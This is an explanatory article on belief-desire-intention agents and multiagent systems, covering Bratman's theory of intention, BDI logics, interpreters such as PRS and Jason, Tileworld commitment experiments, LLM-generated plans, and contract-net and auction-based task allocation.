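# Belief-desire-intention agents and multiagent systems

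## Bratman's theory of intention and the logic built on it

An agent is a computer program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are items of information about the world, some of which may be false. Its desires are situations it would bring about if it could, and they may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has committed itself to, and they shape its later reasoning. The design goes back to *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, a 1987 book about human action by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* traces the software side to the Rational Agency project at the Stanford Research Institute in the mid-1980s. BDI agents later became central to the study of multiagent systems, in which several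 agents share an environment and affect one another.

### Why an agent needs intentions

Planning programs of the 1980s searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a given goal. They typically finished the plan before anything acted on it, which is safe only if the world doesn't change in the meantime. Decision theory starts from a given list of options and picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The theory doesn't account for the time and computation this takes. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack argued that a real agent has to both find and weigh its options in limited time. The longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that events will invalidate the assumptions it started from.

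Bratman's remedy was to treat intention as a state of mind in its own right. The rival view, which he labelled the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention*, reduces an intention to some combination of desires and beliefs. The course notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* present an argument for this reduction. If a mind takes in information and puts out behaviour, then beliefs register the input and desires produce the output, so a theorist should try to build every other state from those two. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, summarise Bratman's answer as the claim that a desire can influence what someone does, while an intention controls it. A lecturer may want to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow and also want to stay at home, without either desire leading her to act. If she intends to speak there, she cancels her other plans and packs her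 laptop.

Intentions help someone short of time in several ways. They give her problems to solve, so once the lecturer has decided to go to Amsterdam, she has to work out how. They also rule out options, since once she intends to drive she has no reason to look at train timetables. They are stable, so she does not reopen the question every hour. They can also be incomplete. A person can intend in autumn to visit Paris in spring and choose the weekend and hotel as the date approaches. On Bratman's account, as Meyer and colleagues give it, a person drops an intention when she has achieved it, when she believes it impossible, or when she gives up a larger intention that it served.

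### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues turned this into a design for a program, and their paper uses an example to show how the parts fit together. A lecturer has adopted a plan to lecture until noon, go to a meeting, and fetch her child from school. She has also decided to read a certain book today but has not yet thought about how to get it.

The *means-end reasoner* takes each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it, using a stored collection of known recipes. In this case, it proposes borrowing the book from the library or buying it at a bookshop. It may run at any time, but it has to run before the plan becomes impossible to finish. The proposals then go to the *compatibility filter*, which checks them against what she already intends. Suppose the library is so far away that she would miss her meeting. The filter removes that option, so she never weighs its merits.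 The remaining options go to *deliberation*, the slow and computationally demanding step that compares them and produces a new intention, in this case to stop at the bookshop.

She still has not decided how to pay, which is useful because she can still buy a book if she also plans to spend all her cash at lunch. The lunch plan conflicts only with paying for the book in cash, so when the means-end reasoner processes the payment step, the filter will leave her credit cards as an option.

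Now suppose a colleague offers to lend her a copy. Nothing in her plans led her to look for this, so the option comes from the *opportunity analyser*, which proposes options in response to changes in the world. Borrowing clashes with her intention to buy, so the compatibility filter rejects it. But a *filter override* runs in parallel, with a list of conditions under which an existing plan should be reconsidered. If the list includes something like "a free way to the same end", the offer goes to deliberation, and she may or may not change her mind. Otherwise, she keeps her plan to buy a copy.

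Filtering saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can often do quickly. They accept that such a quick filter will sometimes let through a bad option or block a good one.

It is harder to decide how sensitive the override should be. The paper explores this question with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment and sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. In one version, Rosie arrives to find the contrast turned right down, and reconsidering the plan is well worth the effort. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie stops to compare repair with replacement and chooses repair, but the gain is too small to justify the deliberation. In a third, Rosie ignores an available spare tube that is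 slightly better and installs the inferior one. The robot has still behaved well, because comparing the two tubes would have delayed more important work.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when an option incompatible with its plans makes it reconsider them, and *bold* when it keeps to its plans regardless. No setting of the override gets every case right, because reducing unhelpful caution increases unhelpful boldness, and vice versa. Researchers later measured this trade-off in a simulated world called Tileworld.

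### Rao and Georgeff's logic

The 1988 design is a block diagram with no formal rules about which combinations of belief, desire and intention make sense. Rao and Georgeff (1991) supplied such rules in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. Each possible world in their logic is a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever different actions are possible. A statement about the future is *optional* if it holds on at least one branch from the present moment, and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them.

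The logic uses branches within a tree to represent the agent's choices and multiple trees to represent uncertainty. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff showed how to derive these trees from the decision trees of decision theory, which contain both points where the agent chooses and points where chance determines the outcome. Their method removes each chance point by making a separate copy of the tree for each possible outcome. The resulting trees contain only choices, with probabilities attached to the trees and payoffs to the branches. For an aircraft in shifting wind, there would be one tree for each wind speed, and its branches would be the speeds and heights the aircraft could fly.

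At any moment the model gives the agent three sets of these worlds: those it believes possible, those that represent its goals, and those it has committed itself to trying to realise. The agent believes a statement if the statement is true in every one of its belief worlds. Goals and intentions work the same way with their own sets. (The 1991 paper speaks of goals, meaning desires that the agent has selected so that they do not conflict. The 1995 paper says "desires" and applies the same axioms.)

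Belief obeys a standard set of axioms that logicians call KD45:

- K: if the agent believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, it believes ψ.
- D: if it believes φ, it does not also believe not-φ.
- 4: if it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
- 5: if it does not believe φ, it believes that it does not.

Desires and intentions have to satisfy only K and D. A further condition, *strong realism*, relates the three sets. Every belief world must have a goal world that is a *sub-world* of it, meaning the same tree with some branches possibly removed, and every goal world must have an intention world that is a sub-world of it. An agent can therefore have as a goal only what it believes it has some way of reaching, and can intend only what is among its goals.

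Another axiom connects intention to behaviour by requiring an agent that intends a single basic action to attempt it, though the attempt may fail. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might reasonably delay the action.

### The dentist

A patient can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that it will hurt without intending the pain. Any logic of intention should allow for this, but it is surprisingly easy to write one that doesn't. A small model, simplified from Rao and Georgeff's, shows how their logic allows for it.

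| World | What happens in it | Sub-world of |
|---|---|---|
| Belief world b | Two branches: go to the dentist (filling and pain), or stay at home (neither) | – |
| Goal world g1 | One branch: filling and pain | b |
| Goal world g2 | One branch: filling, no pain | no belief world |
| Intention world i1 | As g1 | g1 |
| Intention world i2 | As g2 | g2 |

In her only belief world, pain comes with every filling, so she believes that a filling inevitably brings pain. She intends the filling because it happens in both intention worlds, i1 and i2, but she does not intend the pain because it happens only in i1.

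World g2 keeps the pain from being a goal. Strong realism requires a goal world for each belief world, and g1 meets that requirement. It does not require a belief world for each goal world, so the patient may also have goal worlds, such as g2, that match nothing she believes possible. The earlier logic of Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, required every goal world to be one of the belief worlds. That rule excludes g2, so the pain becomes a goal, as does anything else the agent thinks inevitable, such as tomorrow's sunrise.

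Oddly, the patient in this solution avoids intending to suffer only because her goals include a world she believes is impossible. Rao and Georgeff proved that their axioms allow a patient who doesn't intend the pain, but the axioms don't guarantee this result. If g2 and i2 are removed from the table, every condition still holds and she intends the pain. Even when she doesn't intend it, she can use her belief about the pain in planning, for instance to pack a strong painkiller.

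A worse problem arises within intention alone, because the logic includes a rule that the agent intends every logically valid statement. If φ logically implies ψ, then "φ implies ψ" is valid, so the agent intends it. By axiom K, an agent that intends φ must then also intend ψ. The patient therefore intends every logical consequence of having her tooth filled, along with every theorem of logic. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged the problem and noted that a weaker semantics would partly solve it, but they kept the usual semantics.

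Logicians are still working on the repair. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a logic of intention must allow someone to intend one statement without intending another that is logically equivalent. In their own dental example, treatment cuts a patient's chance of losing his teeth from certainty to 50%. By agreeing to it, he intends to have a 50% chance of keeping them but not a 50% chance of losing them. He knows that the two are equivalent, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Khaitovich and Özgün attribute it to control, since the patient can bring about the improvement but can do nothing about the risk that remains.

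A logic that identifies a statement with the set of worlds where it is true cannot make this distinction, because both statements are true in the same worlds. Their system therefore also represents what a statement is about, and lets an agent intend only what is relevant to the decision it faces.

### When an agent may drop an intention

The logic described so far covers an agent at one moment. Rao and Georgeff also defined three *commitment strategies*, which are rules for how long an agent keeps an intention.

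An agent with **blind** commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. An agent with **single-minded** commitment also gives up once it no longer believes success is possible. An agent with **open-minded** commitment keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or the aim is no longer among its goals. For example, a reader may be looking for a book that every shop and library has run out of. If her commitment is blind, she goes on looking. If it is single-minded, she stops when she learns that there are no copies. If it is open-minded, she can stop because she has lost interest.

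The single-minded rule, with the temporal symbols spelled out, is:

INTEND(inevitably eventually φ) → inevitably [ INTEND(inevitably eventually φ) until ( BEL(φ) or not BEL(optionally eventually φ) ) ]

An agent that intends that φ will come about whatever happens keeps that intention on every possible future until it believes φ is true, or no longer believes there is a branch on which φ becomes true. Rao and Georgeff used this strategy in an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. The agent that decided the order of landings kept to its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or that the next one could not make its slot. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate the schedule, though classical decision theory would have required it to.

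Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever. Together with blind commitment, this implies only that the agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded, whether or not it has. To prove that it will actually succeed, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, including those about the future, and they concede that real agents will find this condition hard to meet.

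Cohen and Levesque had instead put persistence into the definition of intention, which they built up in stages. In the simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, an agent has an *achievement goal* when it prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is now false. The goal is *persistent* if the agent will keep it until it believes φ is true or believes φ will never be true. The agent *intends* φ if it has φ as a persistent goal and believes it will bring φ about by its own action.

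This is close to single-minded commitment, but it defines intention as a compound of other attitudes, which Meyer and colleagues find surprising because Bratman had argued so hard against reduction. The original definition also let an agent drop a goal for some other, unspecified reason. This exception is needed for cases like that of a student who is locked out of the dormitory at night and about to climb the wall. The student should stop if somebody opens the door, even though climbing is neither done nor impossible.

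Rao and Georgeff objected mainly to how Cohen and Levesque's theory handles side effects. By their analysis, Cohen and Levesque's patient avoids intending the pain only if she later stops believing that the filling will hurt. Rao and Georgeff took intention as a basic notion instead of defining it, which lets a designer change the commitment strategy without redefining intention. Meyer and colleagues describe several researchers who kept Cohen and Levesque's approach and adjusted the definition, so *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) slightly overstates the case when it claims that later BDI logics all took intention as basic.

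### Too many attitudes, too few, and too slow

By 1995 Rao and Georgeff were answering decision theorists and planning researchers who doubted that an agent needs all three attitudes of belief, desire and intention, as well as sociologists and researchers in distributed artificial intelligence who doubted that these were enough.

The reply to the decision theorists starts from the conditions at an airport. No single reading shows the whole wind field, so the system has to store what it has learned as beliefs. It needs desires because it has several objectives that it may not be able to meet together. It needs intentions because the wind can change while it is calculating or carrying out the result. Recalculating after every change uses up the time for acting, but never recalculating risks following a plan that no longer works. To recalculate only some of the time, the system has to remember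 its last decision, which is its intention.

This is a good argument for storing intentions as a data structure. It doesn't settle whether intentions can be reduced to beliefs and desires, because even someone who thinks they can could agree that a busy program should save the result of its deliberation. The argument also assumes that the agent can detect a significant change instantly, a demanding assumption that Rao and Georgeff state explicitly. They did not rebut the sociologists. They claimed that the three attitudes are necessary, but expressly did not claim that they are sufficient.

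The other criticism was that BDI logics lack complete sets of axioms and that no computer can reason with them efficiently, so they have little to do with working systems. Rao and Georgeff largely agreed. A theorem prover may take an unbounded time to reach an answer, and an agent cannot react while it waits. They kept the logic for specifying agents and checking their behaviour in advance, and put something much simpler in the running program. Its beliefs are plain facts about the present, with no "or" or "if". Its options are plans a programmer wrote beforehand, and its intentions are stacks of partly executed plans, which an interpreter executes step by step. This program is fast enough to use, but it no longer performs the reasoning that the logic describes, so a designer who wants the logic's guarantees has to show separately that the program satisfies them.

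## How a BDI agent runs and when it should change its mind

The program that Rao and Georgeff put in place of their logic is a loop, the BDI interpreter. It works on a queue of events and on the agent's stored beliefs, desires and intentions. In the 1995 version, Rao and Georgeff gave each cycle seven steps:

1. Read the event queue and list the options it opens up.
2. Deliberate, that is, choose some of those options.
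3. Add the chosen options to the intentions.
4. If an intention now calls for a basic action, carry it out.
5. Add to the queue whatever has happened outside in the meantime.
6. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

The last two steps amount to single-minded commitment. An open-minded agent would need one more step that drops intentions whose goal it no longer has.

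The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which dates from 1986, and its successor dMARS run this kind of loop on the simplified beliefs, plans and intentions described earlier, so they can check a belief by looking it up and need no theorem prover. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a precondition that must hold before it can start, and a body of actions and subgoals. To list its options, the agent finds the plans whose trigger matches an event and whose precondition holds.

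An intention stack works much like the call stack of an ordinary program. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the interpreter puts a plan for that subgoal on top of the stack and returns to the lower plan when the upper one finishes. An agent can have several stacks at once, some running and others suspended.

### A robot with three plans

In 1996 Rao reduced PRS to a small abstract language, AgentSpeak(L). Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini developed Jason, an interpreter that extends the language for practical programming. In both, a plan has the form *trigger : precondition <- body*. In the following example, adapted from one of Rao's, a robot clears waste from a road with three lanes, a, b and c. The bin is in lane c.

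```
P1:  +waste(L) : at(L) & bin(B)                     <- pick; !at(B); drop.
P2:  +!at(X)   : at(X)                              <- true.
P3:  +!at(X)   : at(Y) & next(Y,X,Z) & not car(Z)   <- move(Z); !at(X).
```

A plus sign marks something new, and an exclamation mark marks a goal. P1 responds to the new belief that there is waste in lane L, provided the robot is in that lane. P2 and P3 respond to the goal of being in lane X. P2 applies when the robot is already there and has nothing to do. P3 moves the robot one lane closer and then sets the same goal again, unless the robot believes there is a car in the lane it would move into.

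The robot is in lane a when waste appears there. The trace leaves out changes of belief that trigger no plan.

| Cycle | Event | Plan chosen | Step executed | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +waste(a) | P1 | pick | P1: !at(c); drop |
| 2 | – | – | !at(c), which posts an event | P1: waiting for at(c); drop |
| 3 | +!at(c) | P3 | move(b) | P3: !at(c) / P1: waiting; drop |
| 4 | – | – | !at(c), which posts an event | P3: waiting / P1: waiting; drop |
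| 5 | +!at(c) | none | – | empty |

In cycle 3 the triggers of P2 and P3 both match, but the robot is not yet in lane c, so only P3 applies. By cycle 5 a car has entered lane c. P2 doesn't apply because the robot is in lane b, and P3 doesn't apply because of the car. The goal fails, and the interpreter discards the whole stack, leaving the robot in lane b with the waste in its gripper.

Jason posts a failure event at this point, written -!at(c), and a programmer can supply a plan for it:

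```
P4:  -!at(X) : true <- .wait(1000); !at(X).
```

With P4, the robot waits a second and tries again. Once the car has gone, the robot moves to lane c, where P2 applies and finishes at once. The interpreter then returns to P1, and the robot drops the waste in the bin.

Without P4 the robot never recovers, even after the car drives off. The event that started P1 is over, and nothing in the program records that the robot was supposed to keep the road clean. The exercise answers published with Jason describe a similar fault in a cleaning robot that moves on whenever it perceives a new location. If one move fails, the robot perceives no new location and stops for good.

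In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) trace such faults to plans that a change of belief can trigger directly. The designer knows the plan's purpose, but the running intention has no explicit goal. In their extension, every top-level plan serves a stated goal and contains any reactions it needs. A plan can also include a condition that the interpreter uses to check whether the goal has been achieved. The interpreter tests these conditions from the bottom of each stack upwards, because dropping a low goal also removes everything above it. These tests restore step 6 of the 1995 loop. In the robot's program, only P2 checks whether the robot has already arrived.

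### How often to reconsider

The robot gives up when it has no plan left. It is harder to say when an agent should stop and reconsider while its plan still works. Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld in 1990 to study this by experiment. In it, an agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes for points, while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and vanish.

Kinny and Georgeff simplified the game for their 1991 paper *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They removed the tiles, so the agent fills a hole by walking to it. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. One agent replanned after every step, another after four steps, and a third only at the end of a plan.

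When planning was slow, the committed agent did better than the cautious ones. Suppose a hole is twelve steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and each round of planning takes four. An agent that plans once arrives after 16 units, one that plans every four steps after 24, and one that plans at every step after 60. If planning takes only one unit, the times are 13, 15 and 24, and the extra planning is more likely to be worth the delay. In the experiments, the cautious agents caught up when planning was quick and the world changed fast.

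Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that replanned in response to particular events. Replanning when the target hole vanished worked best in an agent that was otherwise fully committed. This makes sense because a vanished hole is easy to notice and makes the rest of the plan worthless.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. Filling holes with tiles of the right shape earned a higher score, and the agent had to refuel, so it had more to deliberate about. The agent also used the filter from the 1988 architecture instead of a fixed replanning interval. The experiment crossed 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination.

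The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was not significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its lead grew and then shrank as the world changed faster. In a slow world there is time to think about everything, so filtering out options helps little. As the pace rises, an agent loses more by spending time thinking, but it also loses more with each opportunity it filters out. In the fastest world both agents scored very poorly.

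Tileworld mostly favours commitment, but it is one artificial game. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes a fast-changing air-combat simulation in which the more cautious agents did better. Its architecture tracks what each subtask depends on, which probably reduces the time needed to notice that a plan is out of date. If so, the result fits Kinny and Georgeff's finding about planning that takes little time.

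Reconsidering at fixed intervals is a crude rule because it ignores what has changed. In 2024 the philosopher Cariani looked for a better one in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. Pollack and Ringuette's original agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth enough extra points, a rule that makes sense only in Tileworld. Comparing the overall desirability of two options would work anywhere, but it takes nearly as much computation as the deliberation it is meant to avoid.

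Schut and colleagues' agent decided whether to reconsider its plan by dividing its average distance from the cells of the grid by the number of new holes since it last deliberated. It kept the plan only if the result was larger than the distance to its target. With an average distance of 10 and a target 6 steps away, the agent keeps its plan after one new hole, when the result is 10, and reconsiders after two, when the result is 5. Cariani objects that this rule ignores what the holes are worth.

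Cariani's own rule looks at single factors that the agent can assess at almost no cost, such as a hole's value or its distance. Each factor *i* has a threshold τᵢ, and the agent deliberates again if, for at least one of them,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

where dᵢ scores an option on that factor. If the agent is heading for a 5-point hole and the threshold for value is 3, it ignores a new 7-point hole but stops to consider a 9-point one. It may still decide to carry on, because a valuable hole can be too far away. The rule has a blind spot for an option that is slightly better on every factor and much better on none, and somebody has to choose the thresholds. Cariani calls for simulations to compare it with the alternatives but does not run any.

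### Sydney and air combat

The landing scheduler described earlier was part of OASIS, the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff used as their main example. OASIS gave every arriving aircraft its own agent. Other agents decided the landing order, modelled the wind, checked trajectories and coordinated the rest, and up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once. To save computation, the aircraft agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient ways of meeting an arrival time. The Sydney trials showed that BDI agents could run in real time on live radar data. Rao and Georgeff published no figures for delays or fuel, so their paper does not show whether the landing sequences were good.

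They did give a number for another system, an air-combat simulator. Changing tactics took two months when the simulator modelled pilots' reasoning with FORTRAN rules, and less than a day after the developers replaced the rules with plans. Rao and Georgeff credit the high-level language, which lets users write down what they know without mastering low-level programming. But this is the developers' own claim about a single project, and rewriting old FORTRAN in any modern language might have saved time. Rao and Georgeff also count it as a strength that users can add a plan without editing the existing ones. Bordini and colleagues, with decades more experience, see a drawback in keeping plans so separate, because nothing in the code shows which ones belong together.

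### Getting a language model to write the plans

A programmer has to write all these plans, and the basic model doesn't learn new ones. The waste robot fails at the first car because its programmer didn't think of cars that stay in the way. Researchers have long tried to connect BDI agents to planning programs, but such programs need a formal description of what each action requires and changes. AgentSpeak(L) doesn't include this description, because an action in it is just a name for a piece of software or hardware.

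Many researchers now use machine learning, especially large language models (LLMs), which learn to generate text from huge quantities of it. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that put machine learning into some part of a BDI agent. Fifty used LLMs, and 38 came with public code. The survey counts BDI agents broadly, including LLM agents that never mention BDI but keep something like beliefs in a text memory.

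Eighty-one of the papers deal with representing beliefs or with planning, but only three deal with filtering intentions and none with generating options. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers are avoiding the steps where an agent most needs output it can verify.

*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, a 2025 conference paper by Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, adds a plan generator to AgentSpeak(L). A programmer can call it as an action inside a plan, or the interpreter can call it whenever no plan applies to an event, as would happen with the car in lane c. The generator sends an LLM the goal, the agent's current beliefs, the goals, beliefs and actions available to it, and an explanation of how plans work. It then turns the reply into plans and adds them to the library.

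The new plans may add goals and beliefs, but they may use only actions the agent already has. If a plan contains a new goal, the agent can call the generator again when it starts to pursue that goal. Since an LLM can take many seconds to answer, Ciatto and colleagues advise suspending only the intention that needs the plan while the others continue.

In this scheme, programmers still write the actions and the initial plans. They now also have to explain in ordinary language what each goal, belief and action means, because an LLM can't reliably infer that from a name.

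In the test, an agent on a grid had to find an object called home. It could see the neighbouring cells and move, but it started with no plans. Ciatto and colleagues ran each of four models five times.

| Source of the plans | Runs that reached home | Plans per run | Plans general enough to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
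| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Expert's reference plans | all | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A plan is "general enough to reuse" if it contains variables, so that it works for reaching any object, not just home. Gemini's plans were the most general but the least successful. Ciatto and colleagues also checked for useless plans and misread goals or beliefs, and had an LLM rate from 0 to 1 how closely each set of plans resembled the expert's. GPT-4.1 came closest, at 0.60, although it misused an existing goal once per run on average.

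The method succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, which shows that it can work. Each of the four models had only five runs on one small task, so the results are weak evidence of which model is better. All four models date from early 2025 or before.

### Talking to Jason agents

ChatBDI, which Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando present in *Let Me Talk to You!*, uses an LLM so that people can chat with existing Jason agents without anyone rewriting the agents' source code. Jason agents exchange formal messages, each with a type, such as *tell* or *achieve*, and content. One type lets an agent send another agent a plan. ChatBDI adds an interpreter agent that uses this type to give all the other agents new plans for listing their vocabulary, sharing their plans and reporting messages they can't process.

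When a user types a sentence, ChatBDI compares it numerically with the expressions the receiving agent already uses. If nothing is close enough, the user sees "not understood". Otherwise, an LLM adapts the closest expression to fit the sentence and picks the message type. An LLM also turns the agent's formal messages into ordinary sentences. Gatti and colleagues connected ChatBDI to an existing auction program, and a human bidder won against the software agents.

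Translating into the formal language was much less reliable than this suggests. In tests across ten subject areas, ChatBDI found the right expression 82.9% of the time and the right message type 63.6% of the time. It got the exact content right 25.2% of the time, and both type and content right 17.5% of the time. These are averages over small models running on a laptop, the best of which reached 45% on content. Some errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, which a simple program could fix.

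Other mistakes matter more. A sentence that begins "tell me" is usually a question, but a model may label it *tell*, the message type for passing on information. The agent would then add a belief instead of answering. Jason records which agent a belief came from, so a programmer can at least trace the mistake.

### Which guarantees survive

In both systems the BDI interpreter still controls execution. It checks triggers and preconditions, and its stacks show which plan led to which action. The agent can perform only actions that programmers have coded, whatever the LLM writes. But the interpreter can't determine whether a permitted action is a good idea or whether a plan will ever finish.

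The reference plans in the grid test illustrate this. If home isn't in sight, the agent moves in a random free direction and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If a wall surrounds home, it wanders forever. Step 7 of the 1995 loop should stop it, but only if some part of the agent recognises that the goal is impossible. An LLM may not help much here. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM systems given unsolvable tasks recognised them in under 10% of episodes.

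One remedy is to check each generated plan before it enters the library, which Ciatto and colleagues leave to future work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that exhaustive checking becomes infeasible as plans grow longer, and that using a second LLM as the checker gives no formal guarantee. The plans in the grid test averaged fewer than two steps, so exhaustive checking might be practical there. But someone would first have to write down what every action requires and changes, which is the work the LLM was supposed to make unnecessary.

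## How multiagent systems research made agents cooperate and bargain

A BDI interpreter runs one agent, but OASIS needed dozens of agents that could agree on a landing order. Researchers had been working on how to divide a job among programs since before BDI agents existed. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, called this distributed problem solving, in which loosely connected programs work on a problem together without central control. The first International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems met in San Francisco in June 1995. In 2002 it merged with a conference on autonomous agents and a workshop on agent theories and languages to form AAMAS, the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (Botti 2025, *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*).

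In 1995 Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings also gave the definition of an intelligent agent that most of the field adopted. It lists four properties:

- **Autonomous:** it works without direct intervention by people or other programs, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Reactive:** it perceives its surroundings and responds to changes in good time.
- **Proactive:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.
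- **Social:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through an agent communication language.

Wooldridge and Jennings called this the weak notion of agency. Their strong notion adds mental states such as beliefs and intentions, so a BDI agent is an agent in both senses.

They also described the *benevolence* assumption, that agents have no conflicting goals and so each one always tries to do what another asks. This is reasonable when one organisation owns all the agents, but it fails when one company's purchasing agent deals with another company's sales agent, and computer networks were making such dealings likely. Researchers then had to allow for agents that would mislead one another if they benefited from it.

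### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) belongs to the cooperative period. In the protocol, a program with a task to hand out is the task's *manager*, and a program that takes it on is a *contractor*. These roles last only as long as the task, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the parts.

Suppose a manager wants a road surveyed, and contractors A, B and C would need 4, 6 and 9 hours.

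1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (such as having a camera), the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
2. **Bids.** Each idle contractor that qualifies ranks the announcement against any others it has received and bids on the one it prefers. Here all three bid, giving their hours.
3. **Award.** The manager chooses A and sends the details it needs to start.
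4. **Report.** A sends back the survey, perhaps after some interim results.

Managers and bidders both choose whom to work with. In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, sensors looked for the nearest manager, while managers looked for a good spread of sensor types. The sensors' bids described their positions and equipment, and the original protocol has no prices.

The contract net doesn't always find the best contractor either. A manager may award the task as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, so if it will accept any time under 7 hours and B is the first to offer one, B gets the work. Bids are binding, so a contractor with several outstanding bids can win two tasks at once and keep one manager waiting. Smith accepted this because letting contractors refuse awards would have taken more messages. If nobody bids, the manager can ask all the other agents to answer immediately.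 The manager waits if they are busy, and may loosen its conditions if they are ineligible.

Nothing in the protocol checks whether A really needs 4 hours. Smith's programs had no reason to misreport that.

### Paying contractors so that honesty pays

Now suppose A, B and C belong to different firms, and 4, 6 and 9 are their costs in money. If the manager pays the winner its own bid, A makes no profit by bidding its true cost. It should bid higher, by an amount that depends on what it expects the others to bid. If A wrongly guesses that B's cost is 8 and bids 7, B can win with an honest bid of 6, and the job costs 6 when A could have done it for 4.

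Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce a result the designer wants. One of its standard tools is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. When bidders compete to perform a task, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. The table shows A's profit when B bids 6 and C bids 9.

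| A's bid | Profit if paid its own bid | Profit if paid the second-lowest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (true cost) | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.9 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 (B wins) | 0 (B wins) |

Under the second rule, A's bid decides whether it wins but not what it is paid. Let *c* be a contractor's cost and *m* its rivals' lowest bid. Winning earns the contractor *m* − *c*, so it wants to win exactly when *m* is above *c*, and bidding *c* achieves that. A higher bid changes the outcome only when *m* lies between *c* and the bid, and the contractor then loses a profitable job. A lower bid changes the outcome only when *m* is below *c*, and the contractor then wins a job at a loss. B, for example, could beat A by bidding 3, but it would receive 4 for work that costs it 6. Bidding its true cost is therefore a contractor's best strategy whatever the others bid, so it doesn't need to guess their bids.

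The proof assumes that contractors act separately. Suppose A persuades B to bid 10. The second-lowest bid is now C's 9, so A earns 5 instead of 2 and can share the extra 3 with B. B also has little incentive to break the deal, because it can take the job from A only by bidding below 4 and losing money.

It also assumes that the task stands alone. For example, the manager might need a second survey, on the next road. A's cost is 4 for each road, or 8 for both. B's cost is 6 for either road alone, but only 7 for both, because it can do them in one trip. Giving both to B is cheapest, but in separate auctions with honest bids A wins each time. B can win the first auction by bidding 3.5, for which it receives 4. If it also wins the second for 4, it makes a profit of 1 on the pair, but if a newcomer takes the second road for almost nothing, B loses 2. B's best first bid now depends on a forecast,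 which the second-price rule was meant to avoid. The manager can instead invite bids on the pair and pay B the 8 that A would have charged. With many tasks, though, the cheapest combination of bids becomes very hard to compute.

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin applied the same thinking to agents that bargain without a manager to run an auction. Their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter* examines what rules the designers of rival agents would accept in advance so that each could build a simple, honest negotiator. In one of their examples, two postmen can swap letters before setting out.

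Suppose two postmen each have a letter for the west house, a round trip of 6 km, and one for the east house, a round trip of 2 km. Alone, each would travel 8 km. A natural rule is to choose the deal that maximises the product of their savings. Under this rule, one postman goes west (saving 2 km) and the other goes east (saving 6 km). A coin toss decides who gets the short trip, so each saves 4 km on average.

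Now the first postman hides his east letter. He appears to have only the 6 km trip west, so sending him there would save him nothing. The rule therefore sends him east, where he also delivers the hidden letter, and he saves 6 km for certain.

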